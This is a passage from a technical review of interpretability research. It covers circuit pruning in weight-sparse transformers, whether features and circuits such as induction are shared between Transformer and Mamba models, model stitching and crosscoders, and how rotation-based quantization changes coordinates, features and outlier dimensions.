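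Pruning could find a circuit even for a nonsense task. Drori used it to look for a circuit that predicts "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name, which the full model has no reason to do. About 30 nodes were enough for more than 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for the real pronoun task. A small circuit is therefore weak evidence of a mechanism unless it is clearly smaller than the circuits pruning can find for a behavior the model lacks.

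Second, an important attention pattern disappeared. In the full model, one head attends strongly to the name when choosing the pronoun. In the pruned model, the same head attends equally to every token. The pruned model can still choose the pronoun correctly because its remaining value nodes are active almost only on names.

Some nodes changed function after pruning. One was positive on male names in the full model but negative on female names in the pruned one. Another distinguished questions from statements only in the pruned model.

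Fourth, Drori tested whether the circuits failed on the same inputs as the model. In the simplified Mary-and-John task, the pronoun must match the first of two names, but every prompt used for pruning paired a male name with a female one. A circuit could therefore succeed by predicting the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, and many of the resulting circuits almost always failed when both names had the same gender. The full model was right 81% of the time on those prompts, so it can't have relied on that shortcut.

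The final normalization contributes to the problem. With most nodes switched off, the residual stream is smaller, so dividing by its size gives the remaining contributions more influence than they have in the full model. When Drori held the divisor at its full-model value, the circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because the circuits generalized better in the larger of two models but worse in the smaller one.

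Drori switched nodes off by setting them to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set each node to its average value. Drori acknowledges that using averages might have given more faithful circuits, though the circuit for the pronoun task would have had around 100 nodes. The replication therefore shows that learned masks can be misleading, but not how misleading the published Python circuits are.

Gao and colleagues had anticipated part of the criticism, acknowledging that their circuits would fail a stricter test in which an irrelevant node's activation can be replaced with any value it takes on ordinary text. They also argued that unnatural activations should harm a circuit much more often than help it, so mean ablation is unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is. The nonsense task casts doubt on this argument, because a search over thousands of masks can find the rare combinations that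 help. In the discussion under Drori's post, a researcher who had seen similar failures in related work suggested ablating random or adversarially chosen subsets of the excluded nodes, so that a circuit can't depend on one helpful combination.

The bracket circuit is the best answer to Drori's criticism because it correctly predicted a failure of the full model. The criticism also concerns the pruning method, not sparse training itself.

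*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) tests individual MLP weights in sparse models without extracting circuits. The researchers removed one weight at a time, found where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model describe those places in a short Python function. A description passed if restoring the weight only where the function applied undid at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25%. On new text, descriptions passed reliably for 15% of the nonzero weights sampled from one of Gao and colleagues' models and 9.6% of those from Drori's sparse model. The rates were 1.5% for a dense model with the same architecture as Drori's and 0.4% for Pythia-70M.

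This is good evidence that sparse training makes individual weights easier to describe, although most nonzero weights still had no reliable description. The size of the advantage is less certain. A looser test, which used a single sample of new text and did not require reliability, gave rates of 17.2% for Drori's sparse model and 9.0% for the dense one. Single weights in dense models have smaller effects, so some may fail the stricter test because those effects are hard to measure.

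### Pruning connections in a dense model

One can also use pruning to find a circuit in an ordinary dense model without changing any of its weights. In *Edge Pruning*, the method of Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, each connection from an earlier component j to a later component i gets a mask z between 0 and 1. Component i then receives

Σⱼ [ zⱼᵢ yⱼ + (1 − zⱼᵢ) ỹⱼ ]

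Here yⱼ is the output of component j on the real prompt and ỹⱼ is its output on an altered prompt, such as one with different names. Training adjusts only the masks, which end up at 0 or 1. Training minimizes the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the full model's while pushing the share of removed connections towards a target.

Bhaskar and colleagues found a circuit for the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small that matched the full model as well as the next-best method's circuit did, but had 2.65 times fewer connections. Their method also perfectly recovered the circuits of two small transformers that a compiler had built from known programs. In CodeLlama-13B, a Meta model for code, a circuit with 0.04% of the connections matched the full model's accuracy on logical expressions. That circuit still has about 1,500 connections, and each joins whole attention heads or MLPs whose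 internal weights remain dense.

This method's target is the full model's own output, so it does not reward building a circuit for a nonsense task. It could still find a shortcut that agrees with the model on every training prompt but fails elsewhere, as in Drori's fourth test. Taking replacements from an altered prompt keeps activations realistic, but it hides any step that is the same for both prompts. In an example from Gao and colleagues, both prompts use the same variable name, so the circuit would seem complete without the part that copies the name, because the altered prompt supplies it.

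### When would a sparse circuit explain a dense model?

Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two kinds of model with "bridges". They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with a pair of translators before every attention and MLP layer. If dᵢ and sᵢ are the dense and sparse residual vectors before layer i, the encoder fᵢ translates dᵢ into sparse activations and the decoder gᵢ translates sᵢ back. Part of the training loss measures the translation errors, each relative to the size of its target:

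error(fᵢ(dᵢ), sᵢ) + error(gᵢ(sᵢ), dᵢ)

Other terms come from hybrid runs, in which one model processes the text up to layer i and the other finishes it. Training penalizes any difference between the hybrid's predictions and the dense model's. The runs switch models only once, because the number of possible mixtures doubles with every layer.

To test the bridges, Gao and colleagues gave a four-layer dense model code containing an opening double quotation mark. They calculated how much the sparse model's quote-type node would change if the mark were single, used the bridge to translate this change, and added the result to the dense model's activations. The probability of a single closing mark rose steeply. A similar edit to a node that tracks whether a line began with a word such as "while" also worked, but less well.

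These edits show that the dense model has a direction carrying the information and that later layers respond to it. An ordinary steering vector computed from examples with single and double marks could probably have the same effect, and computing one requires no claim about how the model closes strings. For the sparse circuit to count as an explanation, editing each of its steps in the dense model should also produce the predicted change at the next step. For example, removing the translated quote detector should stop the dense model's attention from finding the opening mark. The dense model should also make the mistakes that the bridged circuit predicts, which might include overlooking nesting in long lists.

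Close agreement at every bridge would support a claim about what each layer computes, but not about how its components contribute to that computation. A layer with a few sparse heads and a layer with many overlapping dense heads could turn the same input into the same output.

Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, compared circuits in dense and 75% sparse transformers that wrote steps of short logical proofs. Groups of connections in the two models had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.163, barely above the 0.155 expected by chance. The overlap between the ten highest-scoring attention heads was 0.67, but many heads had equal scores, and breaking these ties by head number favored the same numbers in both models. Breaking them at random reduced the overlap to 0.03.

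Low overlap in head numbers is weak evidence that the mechanisms differ, since the numbers need not correspond between separately trained models. In one worked example, the dense and sparse circuits used different components but followed similar steps. In both, a head selected and copied earlier information, and MLPs then raised the right answer's score. However, this description is so coarse that it would fit many transformer circuits.

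### Do sparsified models keep known circuits?

Making a trained model sparser afterwards costs much less than training a sparse one and allows a closer comparison with the original. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, did this for attention. They added a gate to every pair of tokens, which is open with a probability that depends on the same query and key that determine the attention. They then trained the model further to

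minimize the expected number of open gates, subject to: prediction loss ≤ τ

with τ close to the original loss. In GPT-2 small, only 0.22% of the gates stayed open, while the loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. In OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, 0.44% stayed open and the loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. The training texts for GPT-2 were only 64 tokens long, so it is unclear whether its attention would remain this sparse on long documents.

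In the sparsified models, circuits that explained 90% of the preference for the right answer had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections than in the original models. To repeat a string of letters, the sparsified GPT-2 used 9 heads, compared with 61 in the original. The 9 heads clearly showed the pattern of induction heads, a well-known mechanism in dense models that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparsified model carried most of the influence from "large" to "small", compared with more than forty in the original. The features that controlled these five heads were consistent with an earlier analysis of the same kind of prompt by Kamath and colleagues.

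The Mary-and-John task would be a stricter test, because the heads that perform it in GPT-2 small are known. Draye and colleagues report the size of their circuit for this task, but not whether it contains the same heads. The extra training may have moved the task to different heads, since its objective preserves the model's predictions but not its mechanism. The head numbering did not change, so the two sets of heads could be compared directly.

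Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate each weight matrix W as a product AB of two matrices with few nonzero entries. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a small unit that reads from a few coordinates and writes to a few others. They replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small with such products, then adjusted only the nonzero entries. The resulting model had a loss of 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a model they trained sparsely from the start with as many nonzero weights. The factorized model used 20.6 million tokens of text, while the sparsely trained one used 2.9 billion.

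Removing the circuits found in the sparsely trained model did little or no harm on the Mary-and-John task and a task about Python documentation. The factorized model's circuits passed this test of necessity on all four tasks. The sparse model's result seems to contradict Gao and colleagues' finding that their circuits were necessary, but the set-ups differ a lot. Yan and colleagues' sparse model had only 68% of its weights at zero. They also selected units by ranking them with gradients rather than by training masks, and Gao and colleagues had found that gradient ranking gives much larger circuits.

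Yan and colleagues also examined six of the highest-ranked units in the factorized model's Greater-Than circuit. Four responded to numbers, quantities or measurements, which fits the task. Like Draye and colleagues' circuits, this circuit has not yet been compared with the heads already known from the original model.

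## Do different architectures learn the same features and circuits?

A Transformer and a Mamba model trained on the same text share many features. In the most careful comparison so far, their features match almost as well as those of two Transformers trained from different random seeds. However, many of the closest matches are features for single tokens, which any language model needs. There is less evidence about circuits. Both architectures seem to continue a repeated sequence by the same steps, but researchers know less about how Mamba performs indirect object identification or recalls a fact.

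### What does universality claim?

Universality is the hypothesis that separately trained networks learn the same features and circuits. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) traces it to Olah and colleagues (2020), who found similar features in the early layers of different image models, and to Chughtai and colleagues (2023), who studied small networks trained on mathematical group operations. If the hypothesis holds, researchers can learn something about later models from a circuit found in GPT-2, rather than having to start again with every new model.

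The hypothesis can be true at one level and false at another. Two models may represent the same concepts but compute with them differently, or follow the same algorithm with different components. Even within one architecture, comparing components is a poor way to tell whether the algorithm is the same. Tigges and colleagues (2024) found that the heads Pythia used for the Mary-and-John task changed during training but the algorithm did not. A reasonable test would not require Mamba to match a Transformer more closely than Transformers match each other.

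### How does Mamba move information without attention?

An attention head can look back at every earlier token, so a Transformer has to store something for each of them and its memory grows with the text. Each Mamba layer instead keeps a state of fixed size and updates it at every token. Wang and colleagues describe the steps in a simplified form. If rᵢ is the residual stream at token i, the layer computes

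xᵢ = W_in rᵢ

cᵢ = SiLU( Conv(xᵢ, xᵢ₋₁, xᵢ₋₂, xᵢ₋₃) )

hᵢ = F_a(cᵢ) · hᵢ₋₁ + F_b(cᵢ)

sᵢ = hᵢ (W_c cᵢ) + W_d cᵢ

The convolution, Conv, is a weighted sum over the current token and the three before it, and SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. F_a determines how much of the old state h the layer keeps, and F_b determines what it adds. Both depend on the current input, so the layer can store a name and then keep the state almost unchanged over the filler words that follow. W_c cᵢ determines what the layer reads from the state. The layer then multiplies sᵢ by a gate computed from the current token and adds the result to the residual stream.

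How long the state keeps information depends on F_a. If one entry of the state is 5 and F_a is 0.9 at each of the next 20 tokens, that 5 shrinks to about 0.6. If F_a is 0.99, it shrinks to about 4.1. Within one layer, information can travel up to three tokens through the convolution, or any distance through the state if later tokens don't overwrite it.

A Mamba layer combines the roles of attention and an MLP, which is why Mamba-130M has 24 layers and the similarly sized Pythia-160M has 12. The two models have no matching heads or neurons, but both have a residual stream of 768 dimensions, and researchers can train an SAE on either one.

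### How well do the features match?

Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 24,576 features after every layer of Pythia and Mamba. The two models use the same tokenizer and were trained on the same text, a public collection called the Pile, so the token positions line up. For each Pythia feature, they searched all of Mamba's layers for the feature whose activations correlated best with it over a million tokens. These best correlations averaged 0.681.

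To estimate how much correlation arises by chance, they repeated the search with random SAEs of the same size and sparsity, and the average almost never exceeded 0.196. For two higher baselines, they matched Pythia's features to those of a second Pythia trained with a different seed and data order, which gave 0.725, and to those of new SAEs trained on the same Pythia, which gave 0.806.

The match is 0.194 short of perfect even when the model stays the same. Retraining the model lowers the match by another 0.081, and replacing it with Mamba lowers the match by a further 0.044. For more than 60% of Pythia's features, the match with Mamba was within 0.05 of the match with the second Pythia.

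The pattern held when Wang and colleagues changed the set-up:

| Set-up | Mamba | Second Pythia | New SAEs, same Pythia | Extra loss with Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 0.681 | 0.725 | 0.806 | 0.044 |
| Compared on other web text | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| Compared on computer code | 0.745 | 0.782 | 0.806 | 0.037 |
| SAEs with twice as many features | 0.701 | 0.733 | 0.795 | 0.032 |
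| TopK SAEs | 0.643 | 0.680 | 0.726 | 0.037 |
| Models with 2.8 billion parameters | 0.792 | 0.847 | 0.878 | 0.055 |

Changing the comparison text moved Mamba's score by more than the whole effect of architecture. Two sets of figures are in circulation because the preprint, *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024), used the web text in the second row for its main result of 0.74, 0.76 and 0.81.

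The comparison slightly favors Mamba. Mamba has twice as many layers and so about 590,000 candidate features, compared with about 295,000 for the second Pythia, and a larger pool makes a good chance match more likely. The true effect of changing the architecture may therefore be somewhat larger than 0.044.

A more serious gap is that the study didn't compare Mamba with a second Mamba. Matching in the reverse direction, from each Mamba feature to its best partner in Pythia, gave an average of 0.74, compared with 0.681. Wang and colleagues attribute the higher average to Mamba's larger share of simple features, which match easily. Without knowing how well Mamba's features match those of another Mamba, one can't say whether Mamba has learned anything that Pythia lacks.

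The same problem affects their test of RWKV, a third architecture, which they call a hybrid of a recurrent network and a Transformer. Pythia's features had an average best correlation of 0.61 with RWKV's, but RWKV's had only 0.49 with Pythia's. This difference might reflect the architecture, but in the preprint Wang and colleagues also suggest that the SAEs for RWKV may have trained badly. Testing a second RWKV model would help to decide between these explanations.

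### Which features have no match?

The closest matches are mostly simple features. More than a quarter of Pythia's features had a partner in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95, and Wang and colleagues found that the features with the highest correlations typically respond to one particular token, such as a punctuation mark, a prefix or a digit. Both models receive the same tokens and have to represent the current one somehow, so both would almost certainly have a feature for an opening bracket. Matches of this kind are therefore weak evidence that training leads different architectures to the same concepts.

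Features with a broader theme matched less well. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate each feature's complexity from the passages that activated it most, and correlation fell as complexity rose. Most of the complex features had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. In one pair with a correlation of 0.355, one feature responded to kinds of intellectual works and the other to long words about books, videos and events. The two overlap, but they activate most strongly on different examples.

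Complex features also matched less well between the two Pythias, so Wang and colleagues subtract that baseline from each feature's score to isolate the effect of architecture. The correction is sensible, but the average gap of 0.044 includes all the single-token features, for which almost no gap is possible. The effect of architecture may well be larger for complex features alone.

Most Pythia features whose best match in Mamba had a correlation below 0.2 responded to scattered words with no common theme. Wang and colleagues suspect that these features come from noise in training. They found no feature that clearly belonged to only one architecture, but their method would struggle to identify one. A low correlation could mean that Mamba lacks the feature, that the feature is meaningless, or that the two SAEs divide a shared concept differently.

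Matched features also tend to occur at similar relative depths. For example, the best match for a feature in Pythia's layer 4 is usually around Mamba's layer 8. Accidental matches would be unlikely to show this pattern, which suggests that both models build up their representations in a similar order. They may still handle long texts differently. *A Comparative Analysis of Contextual Representation Flow* (2025) traces representations through both kinds of model, token by token and layer by layer, and links the differences to success and failure on long-context tasks.

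### Why do other studies report 99.98% and 5%?

Two papers compare Mamba-130M with a Transformer and reach opposite conclusions. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders* (Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues, 2026) reports that 99.98% of Mamba's features align with one in Pythia-70M. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (Mohan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 5% of features are transferable between Mamba and GPT-2 small.

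Nagaraj and colleagues recorded the tokens on which each feature was active at all, over 10 million tokens of Wikipedia, and took each Mamba feature's highest Jaccard overlap with any Pythia feature. After seeing that all the scores fell between 0.234 and 0.412, they chose to count a feature as aligned if its score was above 0.35. Two features that each fire on 100 tokens have an overlap of 0.35 if they share about 52 of them, and an overlap of 0.412, the highest in the study, if they share about 58.

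Chance alone could produce such scores. If a Mamba feature fires on a share p of all tokens and an unrelated Pythia feature fires on a share q, their expected overlap is

J = pq / (p + q − pq)

For two features that each fire on 1% of tokens, this is 0.005. But if the Pythia feature fires on nearly every token, q is close to 1 and J is close to p. If the Mamba SAE was poorly trained and its features fired on 35% to 41% of tokens, a single Pythia feature that is always on would "match" all of them, with scores in the reported range. Nagaraj and colleagues don't report how often the features fire, so this is only a possibility, but it would explain why nearly all the scores are so alike. Wang and colleagues' scores, by contrast, were spread over almost the whole scale.

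Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge that they have no baseline for chance alignment and that their dictionaries differ in size, with 12,288 features for Mamba and 32,768 for Pythia. The size difference also weakens their explanation of the three features that did not align. One of these responded to web addresses, hyphens and capital letters, while its closest Pythia feature responded only to line breaks after a time in a table. The researchers suggest that Mamba's limited state forces it to pack unrelated formatting into one feature, but the SAE's smaller dictionary could have the same effect.

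Mohan and colleagues present the pessimistic figures in an appendix as their own results. Besides the 5%, they report an activation similarity of 0.78 and a functional similarity of 0.23. However these numbers were calculated, they can't isolate the effect of architecture, because Mamba and GPT-2 also differ in training data and tokenizer. The comparison also lacks a second GPT-2 or second Mamba to show what two models with the same architecture would score.

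The studies also compare different units. Mohan and colleagues' SAE compresses the 768 numbers of an activation to 230, which they describe as a summary of the main variation rather than a large dictionary with an entry for each concept. Each of the 230 numbers probably mixes many features, and two models with identical concepts could mix them differently. The choice of unit can greatly change the measured similarity. When Wang and colleagues matched individual neurons instead of SAE features in the same two models, the average best correlation fell from 0.681 to 0.291.

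A share such as 5% also depends on its cutoff. In *Towards Universality*, over 55% of Pythia's features have a match in Mamba at a correlation cutoff of 0.7, and somewhat more than 25% do at 0.95. The gap to the same-architecture baseline is a better summary than either percentage.

### How do the two architectures continue a repeated sequence?

Induction is the ability to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. After A B … A, the model predicts B. For example, if a text has mentioned "Harry Potter" once, an induction circuit makes "Potter" more likely the next time "Harry" appears.

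When A is followed by B and later appears again, a Transformer predicts B using two attention heads in different layers. At B, the first head attends to the previous token and writes into B's residual stream that A came just before. When A appears again, the second head, called the induction head, uses this information to attend to B and copy it to the output.

Mamba has no heads, so Wang and colleagues looked for its circuit with path patching. This resembles activation patching, but lets the replaced value affect the output only along chosen routes. They ran Mamba on random sequences in which A reappeared 8 to 128 tokens later, and replaced single values with those from a run where B or the first A was a different token. Almost all of the effect came from layer 17:

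| Value replaced in layer 17 | Other run differs in | Change in B's logit |
|---|---|---|
| State just before the second A | B | −8.1 to −10.2 |
| Input to the state at B | B | about 0 |
| Input to the state one token after B | B | −9.1 to −16.8 |
| Convolution's input from B | B | −9.1 to −15.2 |
| Convolution's input from the first A | first A | −8.3 to −11.4 |

The ranges cover the different distances. The effects are large, since a drop of 8 logits makes B about 3,000 times less likely relative to a token whose logit stays the same.

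One can reconstruct the steps from these results. One token after B, the convolution combines A and B, which are both still within its four-token window. Layer 17 writes this combination into its state and carries it forward. When A appears again, the layer uses A to retrieve B from the state. Both architectures therefore join neighboring tokens, store the pair, and look up the second token using the first. Wang and colleagues conclude that the two architectures implement the same algorithm.

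The evidence that Mamba stores the pair is stronger than the evidence for how it looks the pair up. Replacing the first A shows that the stored information ties B to A, but none of these tests changes only the signal used to read the state at the second A. A direct test would store two pairs, A B and C D, then replace the reading signal at the second A with the one that C would produce. If the lookup works as described, Mamba should output D.

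Other layers may help over longer distances. Wang and colleagues name layer 20 as the second most important, but when the repeat was 64 or 128 tokens away, replacing the state in layer 12 lowered B's logit by about 2, compared with 1 or less for layer 20.

The one-token delay is specific to Mamba. When the layer processes B, its convolution window already contains both A and B, so it could store the pair immediately. It stores the pair one token later instead, and Wang and colleagues don't know why. A researcher used to studying Transformers might assume that information about B enters the state at B, patch that position, see no effect, and wrongly conclude that this layer plays no part.

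Mohan and colleagues also report induction in Mamba, but think it needs longer contexts to emerge than it does in a Transformer. They measured the similarity between Mamba's states at matching positions in repeated sequences. These states may be similar only because they have just received the same token, so the similarity is weak evidence that the model uses the earlier occurrence to predict the next token.

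### Names and facts in Mamba

The Mary-and-John task is a harder test of universality because the Transformer's circuit has more steps. Wang and colleagues made a first attempt at it, using sentences such as "Then, Brandon and Mark went to the hospital. Mark gave a computer to", where the answer is "Brandon". At each layer and position, they replaced the input to the state with values from a sentence that used other names. The logit difference between the names changed only when they replaced the input at the token right after a name, so the one-token delay appears here too.

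This shows where the names enter the state, but not what Mamba does with them. Mamba might mark the repeated name and suppress it, as GPT-2 small does, or it might weaken the name's representation in the state when the name appears again. These would be different algorithms that give the same answer. Interchange interventions on the representation of "the repeated name is Mark" could distinguish the two algorithms.

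Mohan and colleagues argue that Mamba concentrates its factual knowledge more than a Transformer does. They disrupted selected parts of the activations in Mamba-130M and GPT-2 small and measured perplexity on nine kinds of fact, such as a country's capital or a musician's record label. They report that perplexity rose by 394% in Mamba but stayed comparatively stable in GPT-2.

The 394% increase is for one kind of fact, the network that first broadcast a program. The average increase over all nine kinds is about 198%, which is still a tripling. A bigger difficulty is that they chose what to disrupt by looking for parts of the activation that vary strongly with Δ, the setting in Mamba that controls how much each new input updates the state. GPT-2 has no such setting, so the method may have missed the parts that hold its facts. Perplexity in GPT-2 fell for seven of the nine kinds of fact after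 the disruption, which suggests that the selected parts weren't helping it to recall them.

The parts selected in Mamba don't look concentrated either. In the layer that the paper studies most closely, 668 of 768 dimensions count as sensitive to Δ. In a separate analysis of the first layer, the sets of dimensions associated with different facts overlapped by about 97%, sharing about 750 dimensions. Because these sets contain nearly the whole activation, they can't show that a fact has a particular location.

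### Can features be carried from one Transformer to another?

Model stitching comes closer than correlation to testing whether two features have the same effect, because it carries a feature from one model into another and tries it out there. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, connected the residual streams of smaller and larger models with an affine map, which is a matrix and an offset:

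h_large ≈ M h_small + c

Such a map converts one model's coordinates into the other's. A steering vector is a difference between two activations, so the offset cancels and the vector v becomes Mv. A probe has to work in the opposite direction. With a second map, h_small ≈ N h_large + k, one can translate the large model's activation first and then apply the small model's probe:

s = w · (N h_large + k) + b

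An SAE needs both maps, N before its encoder and M after its decoder.

Chen and colleagues found that small and large models have highly similar representation spaces. Probes and steering vectors transferred between models worked well. Initializing a large model's SAE from a small model's SAE reduced the compute needed to train it by up to 50%. Semantic and structural features transferred noticeably differently, but some classes of features with specific functions kept their roles.

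Successful stitching is stronger evidence of similarity than Wang and colleagues' feature matching, because a stitching map has to place all the features correctly at once. Their search finds the best match for each feature separately, from hundreds of thousands of candidates.

The map M can only show that the large model contains what the small one has. If the small model's residual stream has 512 dimensions and the large one's has 2,048, M's outputs span at most 512 of them. A good transfer is no evidence about features the large model represents in the remaining directions, and the capabilities that make a larger model more useful or more dangerous might depend on those features.

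Stitching can also be applied to models that aren't Transformers. Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M have residual streams of equal width and share a tokenizer, so one could fit a map between their residual streams, use it to transfer a steering vector from Pythia to Mamba, and test whether the vector has the same effect. This would provide the causal evidence that *Towards Universality* lacks.

### Crosscoders, mixtures of experts and hybrids

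A crosscoder offers another way around the missing shared coordinates. It is an SAE trained on two models at once, with a single list of features z and a separate encoder and decoder for each model:

z = ReLU(E₁h₁ + E₂h₂ + e)

ĥ₁ = D₁z + b₁

ĥ₂ = D₂z + b₂

If a feature's column in D₁ is large and its column in D₂ is close to zero, the feature apparently exists only in the first model. Crosscoders are therefore an attractive way to find features that a new architecture has added or lost.

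Wang and colleagues, who credit the method to Lindsey and colleagues (2024), warn that a crosscoder may report differences that aren't real. Two models can share a concept but respond most strongly to different examples of it, as with the pair of features for books and other works. A crosscoder might list these as two features, each exclusive to one model. As with matching, the remedy is to train a crosscoder on two Transformers that differ only in seed and count the features that seem exclusive to one of them. Only exclusive features in excess of that count in a Transformer-Mamba crosscoder should then be attributed to architecture.

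None of the comparisons above includes a mixture-of-experts model. In this variant of the Transformer, each layer has many MLPs, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. The layer's output is

f(h) = Σₑ pₑ(h) fₑ(h)

where the sum covers only the chosen experts and pₑ is the weight that the router gives to expert e. The residual stream is still there, so feature matching works as before. Circuits are harder to compare, because a component may take part for one prompt and be switched off for the next. Two training runs might also divide the tokens among their experts in different ways. A low overlap between their circuits would then be expected, even if both models followed the same algorithm.

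In hybrid models, which combine attention layers with state-space layers like Mamba's, either kind of layer could perform induction, which means predicting B after A because the pair A B appeared earlier. Path patching could show which kind does. If replacing the state one token after B removes the prediction, the state-space layers carry the pair. If only the attention heads affect the prediction, the model uses the same solution as a Transformer.

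Mohan and colleagues built a modified Mamba that includes a sparse form of attention, and trained it from scratch. Their SAE had 69% of its features active on this model, compared with 19% on the ordinary Mamba. But attention was only one of seven changes, and they didn't test the changes separately. The figure also rose to 60% when they left the architecture unchanged and multiplied some of the ordinary Mamba's activations by 2 or 5. A feature counted as active if its value was above 0.1, so larger activations put more features above that threshold even if the model represents nothing new.

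### Does the similarity come from the data or the architecture?

Nagaraj and colleagues attribute the similarity of their two models to the statistics of language, which they think matter more than the architecture. This is plausible, but they did not vary the training data. Neither did Wang and colleagues, whose main comparison used only models trained on the Pile. They repeated it using three kinds of text to compare the features, but the models' training data stayed the same. Their gap of 0.044 is an estimate of how much a change of architecture reduces the similarity of features when the training data are the same. They give no such estimate for a change of training data.

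Induction suggests how data and architecture might jointly shape what a model learns. Ordinary text is full of repeated names and phrases, so any model that can store pairs of tokens will predict it better by doing so. The data makes induction useful, and the architecture determines how the model implements it. Transformers use two attention heads, while state-space models use a convolution and a state, with a delay of one token.

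One could separate the effects of architecture and training data on features by training a Transformer and a Mamba model on each of two text collections, using one tokenizer for all models and at least two seeds for each combination. If a Transformer's features matched the features of a Mamba model trained on the same text better than those of a Transformer trained on other text, the data would matter more than the architecture. Single-token features should be reported separately, because a shared tokenizer nearly guarantees that they will match whatever the models have learned.

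## What changes when a model is rebuilt to behave the same?

Separately trained models can differ for many reasons, so a cleaner comparison starts from one trained model and rebuilds it to keep its outputs the same. Rotating the residual stream does this exactly, changing every coordinate but not what each head and neuron computes. Fine-tuning a model to work without layer normalization keeps its outputs nearly the same, but some components no longer perform their original function. Distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, preserves behavior least well and keeps only some of the circuits.

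Whether a finding still holds after a model is rebuilt depends on what it describes: a coordinate ("dimension 400 is always large"), a component ("this head copies the name") or an algorithm ("the model finds the repeated name and avoids it").

### Why doesn't rotation change the output?

An orthogonal matrix Q changes a vector's direction but not its length, and its transpose Qᵀ undoes the change. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, proved that one can replace the residual stream h by Qh throughout a transformer without affecting its output. Each matrix that reads from the stream, and each matrix that writes to it, changes to compensate:

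W_read → W_read Qᵀ

W_write → Q W_write

The embedding counts as a writing matrix and the unembedding as a reading matrix. Since W_read Qᵀ Q h = W_read h, every layer receives the same numbers as before.

The obstacle is the normalization each layer applies to its input from the stream. In Llama models this is RMSNorm, which divides h by its overall size and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale α. Rotation doesn't affect the division, because h and Qh have the same length, but it changes what each coordinate holds, so α would scale the wrong quantities. One therefore has to fold α into the next weight matrix before rotating.

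GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average of all the coordinates. As *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, this singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal. *SliceGPT* avoids this by moving the subtraction into the matrices that write to the stream, which leaves only RMSNorm. Normalization still requires a transformation of the stream that preserves length, apart from an overall change of scale, whereas Elhage and colleagues allowed any invertible transformation.

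Suppose the stream has two dimensions and currently holds (3, 1). A clockwise rotation by 45 degrees gives

( (3 + 1)/√2, (1 − 3)/√2 ) ≈ (2.83, −1.41)

Rotating the activation (3, 1) to about (2.83, −1.41) leaves its length at √10, or about 3.16. Before the rotation, a neuron with weights (2, 1) computes 2·3 + 1·1 = 7. Afterward, its weights are about (2.12, −0.71), and it computes 2.12·2.83 + (−0.71)·(−1.41), which is again 7.

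This rotation therefore leaves attention patterns, neuron activations and the effect of ablating a head unchanged. Circuits described in terms of heads and neurons, and claims about the algorithm, need no new experiments after it.

### What happens to features and outlier dimensions?

A frozen SAE fails on a rotated model unless one rotates it too. In the example, a feature that reads the second coordinate had an activation of 1. It now reads −1.41, which ReLU turns into 0, so the feature seems to have disappeared. The remedy is to change the SAE's matrices and its output offset b in the same way as the model's weights:

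E → E Qᵀ, D → Q D, b → Q b

The feature's encoder direction (0, 1) becomes (0.71, 0.71), and it gives a value of 1 again. This conclusion comes only from the algebra, since *SliceGPT* includes no experiments with SAEs.

A random rotation of the 4,096 dimensions in Llama-2-7B typically leaves a direction with a cosine similarity of about 0.016 to the original. Comparing the coordinates directly would make every feature, probe and steering vector appear lost, although none had been. A researcher who doesn't know the rotation can probably recover it by finding the one that best maps the original token embeddings onto the new ones.

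This matters in practice because some popular quantizers rotate the model first. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) uses a Hadamard matrix, whose entries all have the same absolute value. Such a matrix can turn (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4). In Llama-2-7B, the rotation removes the few outlier dimensions with extreme values without changing the model's output.

Only the rounding that follows the rotation degrades the model. With weights, activations and stored attention values all at 4 bits, the rotated Llama-2-7B had a perplexity of 8.37 under RTN, compared with 5.47 at full precision. SmoothQuant, which rescales coordinates without rotating them, gave 83.12. Using GPTQ for the weights lowered the rotated model's perplexity to 6.10. To measure how rounding affects such a model's features, one would first rotate the SAE and check that its readings on the rotated model at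 full precision match the original ones.

Outlier dimensions are thus a property of the coordinates in which training left the model, and the model can compute the same function without them. After rotation, the activation is still large along some direction, but that direction is no longer one of the axes. Training could line up large values with the axes because the learned scale α treats each coordinate separately, or because many optimizers do, but rotating a finished model can't show which is responsible.

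*QuaRot* also rotates values inside the layers. It mixes the outputs of an MLP's neurons just before the last matrix and cancels the mixing in that matrix. The neurons are unchanged, but a tool that reads the input to the last matrix would record mixtures of their outputs. Channels inside an attention head's value vectors change in a similar way, so a claim about one channel doesn't carry over, though a claim about the head does. According to *DFRot* (2024), later methods such as SpinQuant and OSTQuant learn the rotation from data. Two quantized copies of one model may therefore have different coordinates.

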